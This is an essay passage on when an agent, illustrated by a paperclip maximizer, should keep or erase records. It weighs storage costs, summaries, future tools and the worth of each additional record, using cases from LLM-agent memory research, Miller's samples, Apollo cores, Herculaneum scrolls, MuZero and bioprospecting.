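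The value of the original data depends on how much the agent doubts its model. Suppose the agent has summarized a flood log and gives its model a 95% chance of being right. If the model is wrong, the agent will eventually notice, and the original log will then be worth 18 clips. The expected value of keeping the log alongside the summary is 0.05 × 18 = 0.9 clips, so the agent should keep it if that takes less than 0.9 clips' worth of material. An agent that was certain of its model would give the log no value and erase it to save even a little material, so it might never find out if the model was wrong.

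An agent can also compromise between keeping everything and keeping one total. Separate totals for the two halves of the coin data take only 12 bits and would have revealed the swap. But to choose such totals, the agent has to guess in advance roughly what kind of mistake it might be making. The original data protects it against mistakes it did not foresee, including failing to realize what better instruments might one day read from the same object.

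### Summarizing the summary

An agent that keeps a running summary has to revise it as new data comes in. If the summary is exact, these revisions introduce no error. An agent that counts heads in a series of coin flips, for example, can update its total forever, and the total will be as accurate as if it had recounted every flip.

Most summaries are not exact. Suppose that each rewriting of a summary has a 95% chance of preserving any given detail. If the agent always rewrites from the previous summary, a detail has less than a 5% chance of surviving 60 rewritings. If it goes back to the original each time, the detail has a 95% chance of being in the latest version, however many versions came before.

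In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed a more sudden loss in an agent built on a large language model, a system trained to predict text. Such an agent can learn without retraining if it writes down lessons from each task and reads them before the next. These notes are part of its context, the text the model reads when it answers. The researchers tested the agent on AppWorld, a set of tasks that require writing code to operate everyday applications such as email. They used an existing method called Dynamic Cheatsheet and had the model rewrite all its notes at every step.

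| | Length of the notes, in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | – | 63.7 |
| After step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7 |
| After step 61 | 122 | 57.1 |

In a single rewrite, the agent cut its notes by more than 99%, and its accuracy fell below what it had achieved with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. The agent had no other copy of the lessons in its notes, so it could not write a better summary.

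This is one case study, and the long notes had raised accuracy by only 3 points. Most of the loss happened at once rather than through a slow build-up of errors, but repeated rewriting makes a sudden loss more likely too. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of ruining the notes, an agent that rewrote them 60 times would have a 45% chance of ruining them at least once.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues stopped rewriting the notes as a whole. Their system, ACE, keeps the notes as a list of separate items, each with an identifier and a tally of how often it has proved helpful or harmful. The model proposes additions, and an ordinary program merges them into the list and removes duplicates. An agent that updated its notes as it worked averaged 59.5 across AppWorld's measures of success with ACE, compared with 51.9 with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 42.4 for the same model without notes. Part of ACE's lead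 came from also preparing its notes on training tasks. Without that preparation, it scored 56.1.

The items in ACE are still summaries, since they are lessons drawn from the agent's attempts rather than full transcripts. So the results support updating a summary piece by piece, but they are only indirect evidence for keeping raw data. Better evidence may come from a test of labelling financial documents, where the agent had no reliable way to tell whether its answers were right, and its notes lowered its accuracy from 70.7 to 67.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading signals can pollute the notes. If the agent had also kept the documents and its answers, it could recheck a doubtful lesson once it had better feedback, instead of having to trust or delete it.

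Some tasks need very little memory. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle for which a single reusable rule may be enough. Long notes can also be harder to use. According to *GenericAgent* (2026), language models have more trouble finding information in the middle of a long context than at either end, and irrelevant text competes for their attention. Removing the limit on context length would not solve this.

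An agent that has trouble reading a long record doesn't need to erase it. It can work from a short summary and store the original somewhere else, to consult when the summary fails. Its everyday decisions are then as quick as if the original were gone, and the main drawback is the storage space.

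## Why might data that is useless today become useful with better tools?

Tyler's fourth premise was that later tools may be able to reveal things about an object that present tools cannot, provided the object still exists. He thought museums keep old things partly for this reason. The condition is hard to dispute, since no instrument can examine a sample that someone has washed out of its vial. The rest is an empirical claim, and its importance depends on how often better tools arrive, how much they reveal, and how long an object has to last until then. A better tool did arrive in the case of Turner's lost bet on dinosaur colours, but the rock had preserved the evidence without anyone's help. An agent deciding what to keep also needs cases in which someone had to keep storing the object.

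### Old vials and sealed moon rock

In the early 1950s the chemist Stanley Miller passed electric sparks through gases meant to resemble the atmosphere of the early Earth, and amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, formed in the flask. He also built a version of the apparatus that sprayed hot water mist into the sparks, as a steamy volcanic eruption might, and he kept extracts from it. In *The Miller volcanic spark discharge experiment* (2008), Johnson, Cleaves and colleagues reanalysed those extracts and found that the volcanic apparatus had produced a wider variety of amino acids than the textbook version. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Sparks of Life* gives the number as 22, including ten that Miller had not identified.

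The vials from Miller's published experiment also contained more compounds than he knew. NASA's *Miller-Urey Revisited* lists 14 amino acids and five amines, and explains that Miller could not have identified anything present at very low levels. The molecules had been in the vials for more than fifty years. In the later analysis, Johnson and colleagues give only minimum values for the amines, because some of these volatile compounds escaped while the chemists were preparing the samples.

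According to *NASA opens sample taken from the Moon 50 years on* (2022), the Apollo missions brought back 2,196 rock samples, and NASA kept some tubes sealed because it expected new technology to let scientists ask new questions. *Apollo Next Generation Sample Analysis (ANGSA) Samples* (2025) reports that six samples remained unexamined until 2019. They included the two halves of a core that the Apollo 17 astronauts took from the Taurus-Littrow Valley. NASA opened the upper half, which had travelled in an ordinary container, in 2019, and the vacuum-sealed lower half on 23 March 2022, after a team had pierced the inner tube and drawn off the gas. If someone had opened that tube in the 1970s to describe the soil, the gas would have escaped before better instruments existed to study it.

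### Closed scrolls

When Vesuvius erupted in 79 AD, it buried a library at Herculaneum and turned the papyrus scrolls to charcoal. Gizmodo's *AI Unlocks 2,000-Year-Old Herculaneum Scroll Carbonized by Vesuvius* reports that excavators found nearly 2,000 scrolls and charred fragments in the mid-18th century. Scrolls crumbled when scholars tried to unroll them. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Have Deciphered the Surviving Fragments of a 2,000-Year-Old Philosophical Treatise*, every later generation had to choose between opening the scrolls and ruining them, or waiting for better technology and giving up hope of reading them itself.

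People made both choices with the scroll known as PHerc. 1667. Attempts to open it by hand in the nineteenth century, in 1969 and in the 1980s destroyed the outer layers and left a core about 8 cm high, out of an original 19 to 24 cm. On 25 June 2026, the Vesuvius Challenge, a public competition to read the scrolls, announced in *We read an entire scroll* (2026) that its organizers had read all the surviving text without opening the core. They scanned it with high-resolution X-rays, traced the rolled sheet through the scan, flattened it by computer, and trained machine-learning models to detect ink that looks almost the same as the charred papyrus beneath it. Specialists then transcribed the lower parts of about 22 columns of Greek. The text is a treatise on ethics from the second century BC, probably by a Stoic.

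The team also recovered the title of another closed scroll, which identifies it as book 8 of *On Gods* by the Epicurean philosopher Philodemus. Marianas Variety's *Complete text of carbonized Herculaneum scroll unlocked for first time* reports 70 more columns from his *On Vices*. On 2 November 2026, *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) announced the first readable words from a scroll excavated in the 1750s. They are probably a Greek phrase meaning "that which is in itself desirable".

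### Messages that nobody can read yet

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and store it until someone finds a way to decrypt it. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned that adversaries are already doing this. It urged the operators of sensitive US government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

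The NSA was worried about more than quantum computers. Three days later, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, but both companies now plan to move to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Officials also see none, but Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect attacks to improve.

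Moving to new encryption protects only the messages sent afterwards, because a sender cannot re-encrypt a copy that an adversary has already recorded. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses are mathematical and "have always existed", so any recorded message that they affect was already less secure than its sender believed, and the collector lacked only a method of exploiting them. Neither the companies nor the NSA reported that anyone has used the weaknesses on stored traffic, so it is not yet clear that collecting it has been useful.

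Some encrypted messages are not worth storing. Suppose the sender used a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and never used again, and then destroyed every copy of the key. The encrypted text then contains no information about the message except its length, so no future advance in mathematics can recover the message.

### An agent that learns again from its old games

An artificial agent can also get more out of its own records as it improves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to search through possible moves before choosing one. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, added a procedure called Reanalyse, which has four steps:

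1. Pick a position from a stored game.
2. Search ahead from that position with the current version of the network.
3. Record which moves the search favours and how good it judges the position to be.
4. Train the network to predict those judgements, then repeat with the improved network.

The stored positions, moves and rewards never change, but the agent can draw a new lesson from them because a stronger network finds better moves in the same position. An older technique, experience replay, also trains on stored games several times, but it reuses the original lesson each time.

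In the most extreme test, the agent played no games while learning. It learned only from recorded games that an earlier program, DQN, had played across 46 Atari titles. The agent matched or beat DQN on 44 of them and did slightly worse on the other two. Its median score was 265, on a scale where random play scores 0 and DQN scores 100. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the recorded moves, it scored only 54. The same records therefore produced a much stronger player when the agent could reconsider the moves instead of only copying them.

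Reanalysis did not make up for a lack of records. The agent lost at Pong by an average of about 16 points when it had only 1% of the game's stored data, but won by about 16 when it had 10%. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that if the stored games never include a particular action, the agent cannot learn what reward that action brings.

*ReZero* (2024) extends the method by reanalysing the entire store of games, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Reanalyse one of the main reasons agents like MuZero can learn from little data. Developers of language models have also begun to reuse rejected text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) used a language model to rewrite web documents that quality filters had thrown out. Models trained on good web text and the best of the rewritten text did better, on average across 22 tasks, than models trained on the good web text alone. *RePro* (2025)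 trains the rewriting model with the aim of keeping it faithful to the originals. These results are weaker evidence for keeping old records than MuZero's, because some of the benefit could come from knowledge the rewriting model adds.

### Why keep the object as well as the measurements?

Throwing an object away and keeping only its measurements usually saves room, but the measurements usually hold much less information about the past. Whoever made them had one set of questions in mind and one set of instruments. Miller's published list of compounds, for example, could not have revealed the new amino acids that better instruments found in his samples in 2008, because the list left them out.

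Digital records can also become more useful as tools improve. Web archives hold the original code of each page, along with plain text extracted from it. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) found that common extraction tools often strip out or corrupt equations, and ruin computer code that depends on indentation. The tools were designed for ordinary prose, where these errors hardly matter, so the plain text was a poor source when researchers later wanted mathematical text for training language models. *MegaMath* (2025) extracted all the text again from the original pages with a method that preserves equations, which was possible only because the archive had kept those pages.

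Whether an agent needs the original object or only the data already collected from it depends on which tool has improved. Several contestants had read the beginning of the phrase in PHerc. 306B, but the next letters were too faint for the specialists to agree on. Two contestants settled the reading by producing a clearer image from the existing scan of the scroll. Another scroll, PHerc. Paris 4, needed a new scan. At higher resolution, the ink was directly visible in the X-ray data and matched the text that contestants had read from poorer scans in 2023. If the scroll had burned in 2024, before the better scan, the earlier reading could not have been checked this way.

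A large advantage of measurements is that an agent can copy them. Anyone can download the published scans, while each scroll exists in only one place and a fire could destroy it. For a valuable object, the agent should probably keep both the object and its measurements, with the measurements as a backup.

### Holding some of the sample back

When a test destroys the material it examines, the agent has to decide how much of a sample to use now and how much to save. Suppose it has four grams of a rock and each test uses up one gram. The first test today is worth 100 clips, and each further test is worth half as much as the one before, because it mostly repeats what the agent has learned. Saving one gram for a future instrument is worth 60 clips, saving a second is worth another 30, and so on, after allowing for the delay and the chance that the instrument never arrives.

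| Grams tested now | Grams saved | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 187.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 235 |
| 2 | 2 | 240 |
| 1 | 3 | 205 |
| 0 | 4 | 112.5 |

The agent does best to test two grams now and save two, even though each test is worth more today than the corresponding test later. Testing a third gram now would add only 25 clips, while saving it would add 30. In general, the agent should keep testing until the next gram would be worth more if saved.

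It is difficult to open part of a single scroll and preserve the rest, but scholars with hundreds of scrolls can open a few and leave the others alone. With a tool that does no damage, they don't have to choose between preserving a scroll and reading it. Federica Nicolardi, the Vesuvius Challenge's lead papyrologist, told reporters that scholars can now do both, according to Marianas Variety.

### How long is it worth waiting?

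Suppose a record is useless until some tool arrives. Each year there is a chance $L$ that the tool arrives, and the record is then worth $V$ clips. Until then, storing the record uses resources that could have made $c$ clips a year. The agent discounts the future at a yearly rate $r$. If $r$ is 0.05, a clip next year counts for about 5% less than a clip now.

Let $W$ be the value of holding the record while the tool has yet to arrive. Over a short time $\Delta$, the agent pays $c\Delta$ for storage. With probability $L\Delta$ the tool arrives and the agent gets $V$. Otherwise it is back where it started, with a record worth $W$, slightly discounted. So

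$$W=-c\Delta+L\Delta\,V+(1-L\Delta-r\Delta)\,W,$$

which gives

$$W=\frac{LV-c}{L+r}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so the agent should keep the record if the numerator is positive too. The numerator is positive when the chance of the tool becoming available in a given year, multiplied by what the record would then be worth, exceeds the clips spent on a year's storage. With $V=1000$ clips, $L=0.02$ and $c=5$, the agent should keep the record because 20 clips exceeds 5. A higher discount rate makes the record less valuable but never worthless. It is worth 500 clips at $r=0.01$ and 214 at $r=0.05$.

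Impatience doesn't count against waiting here, because each year brings the same bill and the same chance of a payoff. Discounting therefore shrinks the costs and the benefits by the same proportion.

The result changes if the agent knows that the tool cannot arrive for a long time. Suppose nobody could build it for 50 years, after which the yearly chance is 0.02 as before. The agent now pays for 50 years before it has any chance of a return:

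$$W_{50}=e^{-50r}\,\frac{LV-c}{L+r}-\frac{c\,(1-e^{-50r})}{r}.$$

| Discount rate | Tool could arrive at any time | No tool for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 107 |
| 0.0175 | 400 | about 0 |
| 0.05 | 214 | −74 |

If its discount rate is above about 1.75%, the agent should now erase the record. Tyler's reply about looking far ahead is strongest here. The Herculaneum scrolls are an extreme case. To someone in the 1750s, a payoff of a million clips 270 years later would have been worth about 1.4 clips at a discount rate of 5%, or about 67,000 at 1%.

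A standard paperclip maximizer doesn't prefer earlier paperclips to later ones, but it may still have to discount future benefits. If it could use the material in its archive to build factories that multiply at 5% a year, that material is worth more to it now than later. A yearly risk that the record will be destroyed before the tool arrives affects the formula in the same way as an equal increase in the discount rate $r$.

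The agent's estimate of $L$ is likely to be much worse than its estimate of $c$. It may not even know whether a suitable tool is possible. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the tool is possible, and that $L$ is 0.02 if it is. The expected yearly benefit is then 10 clips, more than the 5 clips a year that storage uses, so the agent should start by keeping the record. But each year without a tool is some evidence that none is possible. After about 55 years, the probability that the tool is possible falls to one in four, the expected yearly benefit falls to 5 clips, and the agent should erase the record. An agent that used the simple formula and never revised $L$ would keep the record forever.

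### Are the famous cases typical?

People remember Miller's vials because they turned out to contain something new. Old samples that yield nothing new rarely lead to a paper in *Science*, so an agent that estimated $V$ and $L$ from celebrated discoveries would overestimate both.

To correct for this, an agent would need to know what share of everything in storage ever proves useful. The totals for famous collections give only a rough idea. Six of the 2,196 Apollo samples, or about 0.3%, were kept in reserve unexamined while scientists studied the rest for decades. Hundreds of Herculaneum scrolls remain sealed more than 250 years after their discovery, and nobody had read a rolled one from end to end until PHerc. 1667 in June 2026. Both collections were already famous, so the figures leave out the ordinary boxes in storerooms, which are much more like what an agent would have to decide about.

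Even a useful record may sit unused because nobody thinks of it. Science News reports that the reanalysis of Miller's extracts began when the biologist Antonio Lazcano casually mentioned to a colleague that Miller had some unanalysed vials left over. So $L$ has to include both the chance that the new tool exists and the chance that someone connects it with the old record. An agent with a good index of its archive would be more likely to make that connection than a university department.

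This objection applies less to MuZero's results. The 46 games came from an existing benchmark, and Schrittwieser and colleagues reported the two on which the agent did worse as well as the 44 successes. But the benchmark's designers had collected the games for programs to learn from, so the results can't show how often data stored for another purpose, or for none, becomes useful.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because when someone destroys an object too early, usually nobody finds out what a later tool would have shown. People therefore hear little about the valuable things that someone threw away, just as they hear little about the worthless things that someone kept. The outer layers of PHerc. 1667 are an exception, because the core survived and shows roughly what kind of text was lost.

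Choosing which records to keep matters less when storage takes few resources. In the earlier example, a record worth 1,000 clips once the tool arrived justified up to 20 clips of storage a year. If only one in a hundred similar records will be worth that much and the rest nothing, the average value is 10 clips, so the agent should keep such records only if storing each one takes less than 0.2 clips a year. Old game logs and recorded messages could easily fall below that limit, while crates of rock might not.

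An agent with a large archive can test each new tool on a random sample of old records and count how often it finds something useful. If it tries 100 records and finds nothing, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of the records are useful to it with that tool. Sampling works well for modest benefits that occur fairly often, but badly if one record in ten thousand holds nearly all of the archive's value, because a sample of 100 would miss such records 99% of the time.

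## What limits how much an agent should keep?

An agent with good reason to keep some records still has to decide when to stop. Each additional record usually helps less than the one before, and it uses material the agent could have used for something else.

### The last kilogram

Omohundro (2013) proposes the resource balance principle in *Rational agents have universal drives*. An agent should divide its resources among its parts so that a little more of any resource would raise expected utility by the same amount whichever part received it. If an extra kilogram of steel would raise expected utility more in one part than in another, the agent does better by moving a kilogram there. Omohundro applies the principle to memory, computing power and sense organs.

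Suppose a paperclip maximizer has 100 kg of steel, and each kilogram makes 20 clips. An archive built from $x$ kilograms would raise its output by $200\sqrt{x}$ clips through better decisions. Adding another kilogram to the archive yields about $100/\sqrt{x}$ more clips, which falls to 20 when $x$ reaches 25.

| Steel in the archive (kg) | Clips gained from records | Clips made from the remaining steel | Total |
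|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 720 | 2,320 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

An agent that keeps nothing makes as many clips as one that keeps as much as possible, and both make fewer than an agent with a small archive. The 64 kg archive is too big because its last kilogram added only about 12.5 clips, while a kilogram of wire yields 20. The archive still averages 25 clips per kilogram, so an agent that compared this average with the yield from wire would keep enlarging the archive until it ran out of steel.

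Diminishing returns limit how much an agent keeps only if it has a better use for the resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can check that there are 32, then check again. Each check adds less than the last, but the agent continues as long as nothing else would do more for its goal. By the same reasoning, it might keep an enormous archive of its production records if that made a miscount slightly less likely. A paperclip maximizer can always use the resources to make more paperclips, so an agent with a modest goal might end up with the larger archive.

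A record also loses its value when the agent runs out of decisions to make. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. A paperclip maximizer would be in a similar position once it had turned nearly everything within reach into paperclips. Its records would have hardly any decisions left to improve, so it should turn the archive into paperclips too.

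### Storage, upkeep and search

Storing data takes far less material than keeping objects. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored files in DNA at a density of about 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, 125 zettabytes, roughly as much digital data as people created or copied in 2023, would fit in about 580 kg of DNA, the mass of some 580,000 paperclips. An agent could shrink a collection of rocks or fossils this way only by scanning them and discarding the originals, which would lose whatever the scan missed.

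Keeping a record safe can take several copies, and each one uses more material. Suppose a record is worth 100 clips, and each copy has an independent 10% chance of being lost before the agent needs it. On average, the first copy adds 90 clips, the second 9 and the third 0.9. If each copy takes 2 clips' worth of material and repairs, the agent should keep two. For a record worth 1,000 clips, the third copy adds 9 clips, so the agent should keep three. Many records aren't worth keeping at all, because even the first copy would add less than it uses.

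Search differs from storage and upkeep because adding a record can make all the others harder to find. An agent searching an unsorted archive reads about half of it on average before finding the record it wants. With a sorted index, it can halve the remaining possibilities at each step, so it needs about 20 steps to find one record among a million and 30 to find one among a billion. But the agent must build the index around the questions it expects to ask. An index of floods by date, for example, doesn't help it find every flood that followed a landslide.

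Physics also sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases heat of at least

$$E=kT\ln 2,$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. Erasing those 125 zettabytes, which are $10^{24}$ bits, would take at least 3,000 joules, less than one food calorie.

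Landauer's bound sets a minimum amount of heat released by erasing a record, not by keeping it, so if anything it is a reason to keep records. But present-day memory chips use billions of times as much energy to write a bit, so the bound hardly affects the choice. It also applies only to information that the agent cannot work out from something else. An agent with two identical copies could in principle clear one by comparing it with the other, without releasing the minimum heat. The bound would matter only to an agent whose memory worked close to the physical limit and that erased irreplaceable data on an enormous scale.

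### How much does one more record add?

A record can be worthless because other records would serve just as well. Conservationists had hoped that drug companies would pay to protect wild habitats, since any species in them might contain the next useful compound. This hope resembles Tyler's premise that useless information might become useful later. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, took into account that other species might serve just as well, and calculated a modest upper limit on what one more species would be worth to such a search.

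In their model, every species has the same small chance $p$ of containing the compound, and the company needs to find it only once. One more species therefore helps only if all the others fail. If success is worth $V$ and testing is free, the $n$th species adds

$$pV(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

Suppose a paperclip maximizer needs one fact worth 1,000 clips, and each of its records has a 1% chance of containing it.

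| Number of records | Expected value of the archive | Amount added by the last record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 634 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 999.96 | 0.0004 |

If storing each record takes 1 clip's worth of material, the agent should keep 230 of them.

The thousandth record adds little value, even if each record's chance of success is raised. *Biodiversity Prospecting* (Simpson, Resources magazine, 1997) explains why, using the search for useful compounds in different species. If a compound is common, another species will probably supply it, as tea and coffee both supply caffeine, and if it is rare, an extra species probably lacks it. In the example with clips, the thousandth record adds at most about 0.37 clips, when each record's chance of success is one in a thousand. Simpson compares biodiversity to water, which is indispensable but cheap because it is plentiful. An archive can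 likewise be indispensable as a whole even though its last few records are worth almost nothing.

*Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation* (Costello and Ward, 2007) lists the figures that Simpson and colleagues used for drug searches. Each of 250,000 plant species has a 12-in-a-million chance of success, a success is worth $450 million, and each test costs $3,600. Testing one more species would gain a company $1,800 on average, but the company would reach it only if all the others had failed, which has a probability of about 5%. The extra species is therefore worth about $90 per search. After accounting for about ten searches a year and the small number of species that would disappear with any one hectare, the model gives a value of only $21 per hectare even in western Ecuador, the most valuable area studied.

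Rausser and Small (1999), in *Valuing Research Leads*, reply that drug companies don't test species in random order. Many frogs, for example, secrete toxins because they have no shell to protect them, so a company can test those frogs first. One firm screened venom from only seventy snake species and found an anticoagulant that went on to human trials. Rausser and Small argue that a species that looks promising in advance earns an "information rent" because it spares the company many fruitless tests.

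To illustrate the argument, suppose an agent has an endless supply of ordinary records, each with a 1% chance of holding the fact it needs. If reading a record takes 1 clip's worth of effort, the agent expects to use 100 clips before it finds the fact. If it also has one record with a 10% chance, it reads that one first. Nine times out of ten it then has to search the ordinary records, so it expects to use 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91 clips. The promising record saves 9 clips, while another ordinary record would save nothing.

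The promising record saves the agent 9 clips however valuable the fact is, provided the fact is worth searching for. But if the agent learned to read ten times as efficiently, the record would save it only 0.9 clips. An agent that is very good at searching therefore has less reason to protect any particular promising record, as long as ordinary ones are plentiful.

In 2000 Rausser and Small put the value of land in western Ecuador at $9,177 per hectare, more than 400 times the earlier figure, and attributed the difference to informed search. Costello and Ward tested this by rerunning the model with the species-rich areas searched in different orders. A random order still gave $8,836, and searching the worst areas first gave $8,455. Most of the gap came from other assumptions. Rausser and Small had counted fewer competing species, assumed more searches and cheaper tests, and made the number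 of species rise in proportion to land area. Together with a small coding error, these changes multiply the earlier estimate by 344. Costello and Ward then gathered evidence for more realistic figures and concluded that drug research would pay for little conservation.

Their result does not refute all of Rausser and Small's reply. Land in western Ecuador was worth about 40 times as much as land in central Chile in every search order, because it has more species found nowhere else. Prior knowledge matters a good deal for choosing what to preserve, even though it hardly mattered for the order of the search. An agent that can keep only a tenth of its archive should use what it knows to choose that tenth.

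The model also assumes that all records are alternative sources for the same fact. Logs of a thousand different rivers cannot replace one another, because each may be needed for a different factory. So the more varied an agent's tasks, the more records it can use before they become redundant.

### Choosing in microseconds

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, discard almost all their data before anyone examines it. From 2015 to 2018, bunches of protons crossed about 40 million times a second inside each of its two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS. A full reading of one crossing is about a megabyte, so keeping every reading would have required about 40 terabytes of storage a second for each detector. Custom electronics selected about 100,000 crossings a second, taking a few microseconds to decide on each, and a bank of computers cut those to about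 1,000, or one in 40,000 of the original crossings.

The selection favours signs that physicists expect to matter, such as very energetic particles. If a new kind of particle left none of those signs, the detectors would probably have discarded the evidence permanently. The experiments also keep a small random sample of crossings, which gives physicists some chance of noticing what the selection misses.

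Discarding so much data is safer for physicists running a collider than for someone keeping a river log, because physicists who learn what they missed can change which collisions they record and wait for more of the same kind.

CMS also decides separately whether to store data and when to process it. In 2018 it recorded roughly ten billion extra collisions in raw form and left most of the processing until the collider had shut down and computers were free, a practice called data parking. For some other collisions, it keeps a summary of a few kilobytes instead of the full reading, so that it can record many more of them. An agent should likewise store raw data for later when it has spare storage but little computing time, and keep only summaries when storage is scarcer.

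### Agents that copy their old mistakes

In all these examples, an extra record does no harm beyond the resources it uses. Many agents built on language models store their past work and, for each new task, retrieve the most similar old cases as examples. Experiments have found that keeping everything can also make such an agent less accurate, even when it has plenty of storage.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested an agent that answers questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 stored cases and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The researchers varied which finished tasks each agent stored. Some versions kept work that a language model judged good enough, while others kept only work that matched the correct answer closely enough. Some agents also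 deleted any record they had retrieved several times with poor results on average.

| What the agent kept | Hospital records (% correct) | Driving (% successful) | Network attacks (% correct) | Cases held at the end by the hospital agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original cases | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 | 100 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 | 2,411 |
| Work approved by a language model | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 | 1,881 |
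| The same, with deletion | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 | 1,818 |
| Work checked against correct answers | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 1,012 |
| The same, with deletion | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 | 784 |

Xiong and colleagues found that agents that kept everything did worse than those that learned nothing new. When a new task closely resembled an old one, the agent tended to copy what it had done before, including its mistakes. It then stored the copied mistake as a new case, which it could retrieve later.

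The damage came from errors in the stored cases rather than from the number of cases. When the researchers replaced the driving agent's stored plans with correct ones, it did about as well with every case as with only those the language model had approved. Deleting cases helped reliably only when the agent could check its work against correct answers, which an agent in ordinary use seldom has. When the language model judged the work instead, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy by more than seven points. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different for current models.

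An outdated conclusion can cause the same trouble as a mistake. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), an agent's memory contained a false fact and conclusions drawn from it. When only the fact was corrected, the agent answered 90.7% of 462 questions correctly. Removing the outdated conclusion as well raised this to 99.6%. Replacing it with an irrelevant statement of the same form and length gave 99.1%, so the harm came almost entirely from the conclusion's content, not its length.

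In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared storing transcripts of an agent's past attempts with storing general rules the agent had drawn from them. Three language models worked through household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, adding to their memories over ten rounds. Agents that stored transcripts succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks on average, compared with 49.0% for those that stored rules and 49.3% for those that stored both. The best design, at 59.9%, kept the transcripts, wrote new guidance when a task seemed to need it, and discarded that guidance afterwards.

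A more direct test changed only whether the agent stored that guidance for later. Storing it lowered success by 3.3 to 28 points across all four settings that Wang and colleagues tried. A faulty rule leads to faulty actions, which go into the transcripts, so the agent may derive the same rule again even after it is deleted. Still, the results support keeping the original data rather than a summary, as the case of context collapse did.

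In *Let Them Sleep*, Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues (2026) instead had their agent group its recent failures every ten tasks, turn each group into a short rule and delete the original episodes. They report gains of 7.6 to 11.9 points in three settings. The largest group of tests, on software problems, was a simulation, so it is weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues' runs. On questions about long conversations, the pruned memory levelled off at about 472 entries, compared with 675 for an agent that kept everything, and accuracy was 7.6 points higher.

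On one of those conversations, however, the agent deleted 43% of its memory and finished 19.5 points below the version that kept everything. Chauhan and colleagues trace this to their assumption that a record involved in a failure had caused it. The assumption is reasonable when the record is out of date but wrong when the task is simply hard, so an agent that always relies on it will delete good records fastest when its work is most difficult.

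### Does the agent need to erase anything?

These agents did better after deleting records because they could not tell which ones to ignore. Labelling the misleading records instead of erasing them may also work.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. One version of an agent kept every statement, while another overwrote each old statement with the new one. Both used the same method to find the best match for a question, so their first result was always identical. The other results included outdated statements only if the agent had kept them. A language model then answered from the first five results, and the table gives the percentage it got right.

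| Language model | Memory | Without dates | With dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Keeps everything | 32.7 | 98.3 |
| Smaller | Overwrites old facts | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Larger | Keeps everything | 68.4 | 95.7 |
| Larger | Overwrites old facts | 97.9 | 97.2 |

Without dates, the agent that kept everything seemed to have far too much in its memory. Showing the year beside each statement removed nearly all of its disadvantage, even though it still held about twice as many statements. Dates help only if they are accurate, and Murshed notes that overwriting may be better when they are not, or when space is short. But overwriting can also cause permanent errors. In one system, a small model that edited stored facts sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement had not mentioned.

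An agent can also keep its whole archive and decide what to leave out each time it answers a question. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, built a system that hides a person's previous employer when asked about the current one, but retrieves the old record when asked where the person used to work. When they turned off the hiding, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 68.6% on questions about conversations, and from 93.6% to 60.3% on questions about facts that had changed. Permanently deleting old records might have prevented much of that loss, but the agent could then no longer have answered questions about the past.

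Many memory failures come from retrieving too little rather than keeping too much. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) examined 75 wrong answers from the best-performing agents on three kinds of task. Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 recommendation errors. But in 18 of the 25 recall errors and all 25 reasoning errors, the agent had retrieved only part of what it needed, and deleting records would not have supplied the rest.

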